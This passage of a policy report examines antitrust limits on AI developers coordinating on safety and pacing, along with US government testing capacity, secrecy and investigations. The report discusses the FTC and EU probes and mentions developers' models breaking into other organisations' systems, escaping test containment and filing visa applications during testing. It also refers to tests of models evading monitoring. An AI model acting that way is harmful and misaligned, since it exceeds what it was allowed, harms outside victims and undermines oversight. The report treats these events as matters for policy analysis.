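Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, often by showing that the companies have enough of the market to raise prices or hold back quality. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement has a competitive benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the outcome depends heavily on which test the court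 applies.

Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because output includes the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity.

A safety motive may not do much to defend an agreement between developers under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, ruling that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

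The benefit therefore has to be one that improves competition. If joint testing makes an AI coding tool less likely to delete a customer's files, customers get a better product, and a court can count that benefit. If an agreement stops a model from helping a stranger make a pathogen, most of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from the developer. Agreements are most useful in cases like the second, where developers would otherwise free-ride on each other's precautions, but antitrust law gives those agreements the least credit.

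### From sharing a warning to slowing down together

Sharing a vulnerability carries the least antitrust risk of any form of cooperation. If one developer tells another about a trick that gets past both companies' safeguards, each still decides for itself what to build, what to charge and when to release it. Mondaq puts model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques in this lowest-risk group. The risk comes from adding other details, such as the launch date of the model in which the developer found the flaw.

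Joint testing is a little riskier. If two developers pooled their staff to build a better test for biological risks and ran it on each other's models, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, since the project would produce something useful. But the results would show each company how good its rival's next model is, and either might then speed up or slow down its own work. An outside tester who gives each developer only its own results would avoid most of this problem.

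Antitrust risk also depends on the size of the partners. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines describing collaborations that they would normally leave alone. One test was whether the partners' combined market share was below 20%, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. For joint research, it was enough that at least three independent rivals had the means and the incentive to do similar work. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint project, only Meta and xAI would remain of the five leading American developers. The project would meet the three-rival test only if the agencies also counted a company such as Microsoft or a Chinese developer. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July,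 according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

Common release criteria are harder to judge. Companies in many industries agree on safety standards, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. A published test carries little antitrust risk if any developer may use it and remains free to release a model that fails. The risk is much greater if developers promise each other not to release a model that fails, because each gives up some control over when to sell. It is greater still if the criteria keep a rival out of the market.

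Companies have abused safety standards in this way before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, arguing that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. The largest of them and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company could be liable. Open-model developers who worry about safety criteria written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fear being shut out in a similar way.

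An agreed slowdown is the riskiest of the four. If the agreement does nothing except delay better models, a court could call it a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition, and hold it illegal per se. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification could save such an agreement. The firm says a court would look very differently at an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

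### Protection short of an exemption

Developers who want legal comfort have several options that stop short of an exemption.

| Tool | What it covers | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on private suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 statement on cyber threat information | Technical details of attacks and defences | They have said such sharing is unlikely to concern them | None directly, though a judge may find it persuasive |
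| Business review letter | One plan that the companies describe in advance | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the plan | None directly, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and production, and some standards bodies | They must use the rule of reason | Courts must use the rule of reason, and companies that register avoid triple damages |

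Private plaintiffs who win antitrust suits can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, independently of the federal government. In April 2026, a jury found that the ticketing company Live Nation had broken antitrust law, in a case that a group of states had continued after the Justice Department settled, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

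In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement concerned technical material, such as attack signatures, and did not address agreements about output or strategic plans. It is therefore a good model for sharing jailbreaks but of little use for coordinating the pace of development. The 2015 information-sharing law does provide an antitrust exemption, but only for cybersecurity.

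A company that wants a business review letter describes its plans to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge them. The division relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter that it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, draw a single lesson from the two events about the value and limits of such letters. The 1987 letter lasted 39 years, so the letters have some value, but a developer that builds a testing programme around one can't be sure that the next administration will honour it.

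Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 and widened it later. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture within 90 days of signing the agreement owe only the actual loss, instead of triple that amount, if a court later finds the venture illegal. For example, if an illegal joint testing project cost 10 million subscribers $12 each, the developers would owe $120 million instead of $360 million.

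The act excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, except as needed to protect the venture's secrets. A joint laboratory for safety tests could therefore qualify, but a promise to delay the next training run would not. The act also covers organisations that develop standards, provided that they are open and balance the interests involved, but this provision does not cover the companies that take part. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might get some protection from it if the body were open enough, but the three founders would get none.

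None of the three tools gives immunity from private suits. Mondaq points out that an agency can explain how it interprets the law but cannot create an exemption that Congress has not written.

### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI systems were speeding up their own development faster than safety research could follow, and cited the July attack on Hugging Face as proof that existing safeguards were too weak. He proposed three steps:

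1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits.
3. Governments extend the coordination to the rest of the world, with inspections.

Antitrust law mainly affects the middle step, in which developers make agreements with each other, because a company can invite evaluators by itself and governments can make treaties. Developers might agree that a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate must pass alignment tests before they develop it further. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in these discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,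 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, as the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller (2026) noted. Microsoft's Satya Nadella later welcomed "deliberate pacing". But Altman thought companies could give the public more assurance without waiting for an exemption or a law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

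On 15 September, three days after the essay, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told a Washington audience that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He had already said in August that competition between model developers looked healthy. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, later made the same argument at greater length and added that heavy rules would burden new companies most.

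The Justice Department was more welcoming. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber guidance to cover new threats from AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the exemption they wanted as broad, unlike Amodei's "narrow waiver".

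### Does uncertainty stop useful cooperation?

Many antitrust specialists think the companies already have the legal room they need to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one, and several warned that Congress would write a bad one. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the experts and did not name them, so their reasons matter more than how many held each view.

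Yet many of the same experts wanted guidance from the agencies, and one who opposed an exemption accepted that the lack of one might deter companies from useful projects. Something similar happened before 2015, when lawyers' warnings kept companies from sharing threat data. Developers also have less official advice to rely on now than before December 2024.

The evidence from AI is mixed, but fear of antitrust liability does not look strong for ordinary information sharing. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information without any antitrust waiver, and by mid-September 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks. The law seems to deter agreements to slow AI development most, less because it is uncertain than because such agreements carry a fairly clear risk of being illegal. New guidance would help a company that wants to run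 joint tests, but it would do little for a group that wants to slow down together, because no agency can promise that a private plaintiff won't sue.

### The suit over the slowdown

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed such a suit on 18 September, within a week of the essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in San Francisco, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

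The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work for safety, but they object to collective restraint as a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

Their main evidence is the public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

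This evidence shows that the companies' leaders liked the same idea, but an antitrust case requires an agreement. Rivals can reach the same view separately, and the Hugging Face attack gave each of them a reason to. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because competitors have a protected right to petition the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers were harmed, which is hard while developers keep releasing better models.

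Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can discourage cooperation. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages about one another. A company's lawyers may then advise against meetings that are legal.

### Regular meetings under the White House Accord

Eleven days after the suit, the White House Accord committed its six signatories to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. Altman has since relied on this promise, arguing in a November post that discussing a common measure of AI progress would further the Accord's goals (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

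The president's signature does not change what the companies may lawfully agree to at those meetings. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of the scheme and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the court said that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how they could obtain it.

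Congress has since created other ways for companies to cooperate. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements that give participating companies an antitrust defence, and officials used this power to coordinate medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the government has to follow a set procedure and supervise the meetings. Nothing reported about the Accord suggests it was set up this way.

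In practice, the Accord makes a federal suit less likely while Trump is president, since the Justice Department would have to attack meetings that the White House asked for. It protects the companies much less from anyone else. Private plaintiffs have four years to sue for damages, so they could sue over an agreement made in December 2026 well after Trump's term ends in January 2029. They could also use the meetings as evidence that the companies had a chance to make a deal, though that alone would not prove they made one. The companies can reduce this risk by using written agendas, taking minutes, having lawyers in the room, and not discussing release dates or training plans.

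### An agreed limit on capability

OpenAI soon proposed discussing that kind of subject. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which called for limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its own internal code:

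| Model or range | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, the recent model about 47%, and a model in the last range would give it about 50%. Pachocki credits these small steps on the scale with large jumps in ability.

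On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a general proposal that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, raise the limit over time, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI was describing a free-rider problem, in which a company that takes a precaution can lose ground to rivals that don't. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

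On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with perplexity figures for Claude models and argued that perplexity alone was a poor limit. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of training. Developers can then make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning, which barely changes its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's own models with their scores on a general capability index.

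| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

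An agreement not to train a model past a certain score is a promise between competitors to cap the quality of what they sell, and a plaintiff would call it a naked restriction on output. The companies would reply that the limit is part of a wider safety programme and that courts should be slow to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement per se. Even if the court agreed and applied the rule of reason, the largest developers would have the market power that a plaintiff needs to show, and the safety benefit would still go mostly to people who aren't their customers. Kaplan's figures would then help the plaintiff, because a limit that stops the weaker model and allows the stronger one restricts competition without clearly reducing the danger.

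The antitrust risk would also depend on how the companies adopt the limit. A company that acts alone takes little risk. OpenAI can publish its own figures and stop at a limit it has chosen, and Anthropic can delay its own training, as it did on 30 November when it announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of its next model. Frontier safety frameworks also carry little antitrust risk because each developer writes its own thresholds. The risk grows if a company says it will stop only if the others do, and the companies then use one another's figures to check that everyone has kept the agreement.

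Anthropic's chief executive asked for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published hours before OpenAI's proposal. The law would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a dangerous model, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks only a law can bring widespread compliance. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. But Congress would have to pass it, and Ferguson's suspicion that incumbents want rules to keep out challengers applies to a statute as much as to a waiver.

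## Secrecy, capacity and distrust between companies and governments

Antitrust law restricts agreements among developers, but it matters much less when a developer deals only with the government. Companies and agencies still withhold information from each other. Officials have shown their testing rules to only part of the industry, and a company that admits its models' mistakes can expect to be investigated. The government also has few people who can test a frontier model, and it keeps changing whom they report to.

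### Rules that outsiders can't read

Officials have good reason to keep hacking tests secret. If the questions got out, a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes in the tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the director of the NSA, who decides which models the June order covers, runs an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. NIST publishes drafts and asks for comments, as it did with its guide to uplift studies, while intelligence agencies rarely do either.

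Only people with security clearances can see classified tests. A clearance can take months and needs a government sponsor. Clearances are generally open only to American citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. A large developer with defence contracts already has cleared staff, but a start-up may have none.

The need to keep the whole August framework secret is less clear. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were protecting national security or didn't want outside experts' opinions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

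Secrecy hurts smaller developers most directly. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August briefing, while Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were there. Either way, a developer that wasn't there can't read the definitions and plan a release around them. The largest companies can also learn what officials expect by working with them. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google said in July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The list of "trusted partners" that get early access to the strongest models is also secret, so a small security firm can't find out how to get on it.

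Developers of open-weight models fear losing customers to closed models that seem government-approved, but they might also gain from being excluded. Some people told Nolan that exclusion could help companies that are trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. A published text could at least make clear that exclusion implies nothing about a model's safety.

Outside researchers can't correct a test they haven't seen. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*) that earlier methods for testing AI agents checked only the final result. Under such a test, an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake on the way still gets a full score. A researcher who spots this flaw in a published benchmark can write a paper about it, but if the classified benchmark has the same flaw, only cleared insiders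 could notice it.

Allied governments depend on American decisions that they can't examine. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for allies as well as adversaries. Britain is better placed than most because its AI Security Institute (AISI) was running Mythos 5 in July, it has an agreement with CAISI, and British intelligence works closely with the NSA. Countries such as Japan and Germany have weaker intelligence ties, so their hospitals and banks may have to wait for a public release to learn what a model can do.

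Critics mostly want the government to publish the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, argued that a rulebook known only to companies can't protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But officials could publish much of the framework without moving the work to another agency. They could release the definitions, the names of the deciding offices, the deadlines and a way to appeal, while keeping the hacking tasks and perhaps the exact threshold classified.

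### Trade secrets and public records

Companies have their own secrets to protect. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, so a developer might fear that a rival or a journalist could request CAISI's report on its next model.

The law already protects developers' secrets fairly well. Agencies can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made that easier by ruling that information is confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency does not have to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can be fired and imprisoned.

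A model's architecture is clearly commercial information, but a report that the model lied to its testers may not be. An agency must also release any parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. This uncertainty helps explain why Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum asked Congress for clearer guidance on what the public could obtain.

The same protection can keep the public from learning about a danger. But the August framework is the government's own document, so trade secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold it from the nonprofit that sued, though classification could be a strong one.

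CAISI and the developers could settle most of this before a test begins. Their testing agreement could copy METR's terms with Anthropic, which limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, and could also require a public summary for each model. The White House would also have to let CAISI publish again.

### A $10 million testing unit

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. Estimates of the British institute's budget range from almost six to about eight times CAISI's, largely depending on whether the loan is counted. California's strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is 50 times what Congress gave CAISI.

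The standard federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and the leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. If an employee costs CAISI $250,000 a year, including benefits and an office, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Transformer reports that CAISI nonetheless has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

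A small staff limits how deeply testers can look. They need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that happens once in 100. Somebody also has to examine each run, as Kapoor's flight example shows. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. If a person can read 100 transcripts a day, all 40 of our imaginary employees would need seven weeks to review that many. They could have AI sort the transcripts first, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, but they would lose some human judgement.

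It also limits speed. If five developers each release four important models a year and every review takes 30 days, testers will average between one and two reviews at a time. Releases tend to bunch together, though, so some months might bring four. The testers would then have to cut some tests short or ask a developer to wait, which the developer could refuse to do.

CISA, which helped design the testing framework and runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, has been shrinking. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that it has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and that the administration has proposed cutting another $385 million and about 867 posts. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said the cuts would hit the programmes that warn utilities and states about threats. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, wouldn't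 commit to asking for more money before studying its needs. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*.

Giving CAISI more resources has bipartisan support. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Transformer reports that House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million. According to FedScoop, Obernolte withdrew a $100 million amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants experts to come for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service between better-paid jobs. That would help with recruitment, but many testers would then expect to work next for a company whose models they test.

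OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. Developers benefit from a competent tester, which can find flaws before customers do and make their safety claims more believable. Public funding is still better than developer funding, because a testing unit that relies on developers for its budget can't easily publish a bad result.

### New names, new directors and divided authority

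Much of the government's role depends on executive orders, which a new president can revoke in a day. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under Biden's 2023 order that would have required developers to report their safety tests every quarter. The rule was still unfinished when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the regular reports never began.

The US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing unit, also nearly disappeared. On the first day of Trump's term, the federal personnel office sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff. That group included virtually everyone at the institute, according to Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The administration later softened the memo, and the institute survived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February after a year in the post, as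 CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. CAISI still had to test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also had to assess foreign models, track international competition and protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The same unit therefore tests American developers' products and argues on those developers' behalf abroad.

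Some groups had been losing influence before the change. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalled a November 2023 workshop at which NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. Oduro, who works at the research institute Data & Society, had asked unsuccessfully for every group to address concerns such as discrimination. Lutnick's changes went further by making CAISI "industry's primary point of contact", whereas the old institute's mission had included working with academics and civil society.

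CAISI then lost two directors within about three months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The staff kept testing throughout, but developers can't tell whether a new director will honor an understanding reached with the previous one.

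Nobody was clearly in charge of the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department issued the restriction, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official kept pushing demands closer to Sacks's views.

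In October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists three other leaders: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force's recommendations are due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

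Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at hacking and may help with biological weapons, and that it breaks into a supplier's network during a test. The developer would have to deal with most of these offices:

| The developer's problem | Who handles it | What complicates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the testing scheme covers the model | The NSA's director | The Treasury and CISA share the work of setting the threshold; NIST is only consulted |
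| Tests for biological risks | CAISI | It has no permanent director |
| Software flaws that the model found | CISA, through Gold Eagle | CISA has lost many of its staff |
| The break-in | Clayton's task force | It hasn't settled how companies should report |
| Claims that the company misled customers | The FTC | Its chair also helps to lead the task force |
| Whether foreigners may use the model | The Commerce Department | White House officials shaped its last decision |

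The administration planned in October to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official gave "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department as the reason. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen. CAISI had little influence on the June decision, so it could gain some, but reporting to the president's staff will make it harder for CAISI to publish something the president dislikes.

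Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a legal basis that a new president couldn't revoke by order, and would commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, War (the new name for Defense) or State, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department has experience with national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A statute would list CAISI's duties but wouldn't by itself stop the White House from choosing a pliable director, so a duty to publish summaries would be worth adding.

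### What happens to companies that disclose

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating both companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent them subpoenas, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they also asked for marketing materials and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before.

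The FTC took its first steps toward investigating OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. A senior FTC official similarly told Reuters that the attack made an existing concern more urgent. The companies' disclosures therefore didn't start the investigation, though they probably sped it up and gave the FTC more to examine.

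The European case is less advanced. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had sent each company two requests and received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). This case follows much more directly from the disclosures, since the Commission asked about the incidents themselves and whether they affected anyone in Europe.

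The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This seems fair to the victims, who were harmed whatever the purpose of the test. It also means that whether an experiment is exempt or illegal depends on whether containment holds, which a developer usually learns only afterwards.

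To illustrate the deterrent with invented figures, suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $50 million in legal fees and lost business, and that hiding it costs $200 million if the truth comes out. A company that cares only about money will disclose if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. The chance is well above that for an attack on another company, because the victim may notice. A near miss inside the developer's own network might have a 5% chance of coming out, so the company would keep quiet.

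A government can change that calculation. It could cut the cost of disclosure to $10 million by being more lenient with companies that report, or raise the cost of concealment to $1 billion. Either change would make disclosure worthwhile at a 5% chance of discovery. Harsher treatment of concealment keeps companies accountable for the incident itself, but it may also make them less willing to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that doesn't search has no findings to conceal. Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers also encourage disclosure by making discovery more likely.

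There is little evidence that investigations have stopped companies from disclosing problems. In October, after the FTC confirmed its investigation, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications during testing. But the department already had the applications, so Anthropic may have expected it to find out anyway. Nobody outside the companies can know how many near misses they have kept to themselves.

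Clayton's task force responded to Anthropic's report by saying that notifying victims and repairing the damage is not optional, and that it would not tolerate late reports. It gave no penalties or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. Clayton has since said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and also said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible. These aims are compatible in principle, but a company that speaks candidly to the task force may be doing so while the FTC, whose chair helps lead the task force, is investigating the company.

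American criminal law offers one way to combine leniency with accountability. The Justice Department generally declines to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the harm, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A similar policy for AI could spare companies a fine if they report promptly, without limiting victims' claims. It would work better if one office received the reports and another imposed penalties, as in aviation, where NASA collects safety reports and the FAA enforces the rules.

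Evaluators may also need some protection. The senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency would seek information and testimony from METR as well as the developers. METR is an obvious witness because it has had inside access to Anthropic and OpenAI. But if investigators routinely use embedded evaluators as a source, developers' lawyers will want evaluators to see less.

### Who gets to judge

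The people who know best how to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one. Burns lost his job after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate worry, since CAISI's director sees competitors' unreleased models and might still own shares in his old employer. But CAISI could address this by requiring him to sell the shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic. Christiano, who came from OpenAI, was still in his post in July, which suggests that officials objected to Anthropic in particular. Transformer also attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

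The suspicion is partly ideological. In early 2025 many people in Washington believed that the safety institute existed to make AI "woke", according to Hyperdimensional, which called for preserving the institute and increasing its budget. The newsletter's author knew of no document from the institute that deserved the label. Work on bias and misinformation came mostly from its parent, NIST, while the institute's own staff worried about catastrophic misuse. Publishing the tests would help, because anyone who suspects political bias in a test of hacking ability could read the tasks.

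Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over who sets the limits on a model's use. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department effectively blacklisted the company in February 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

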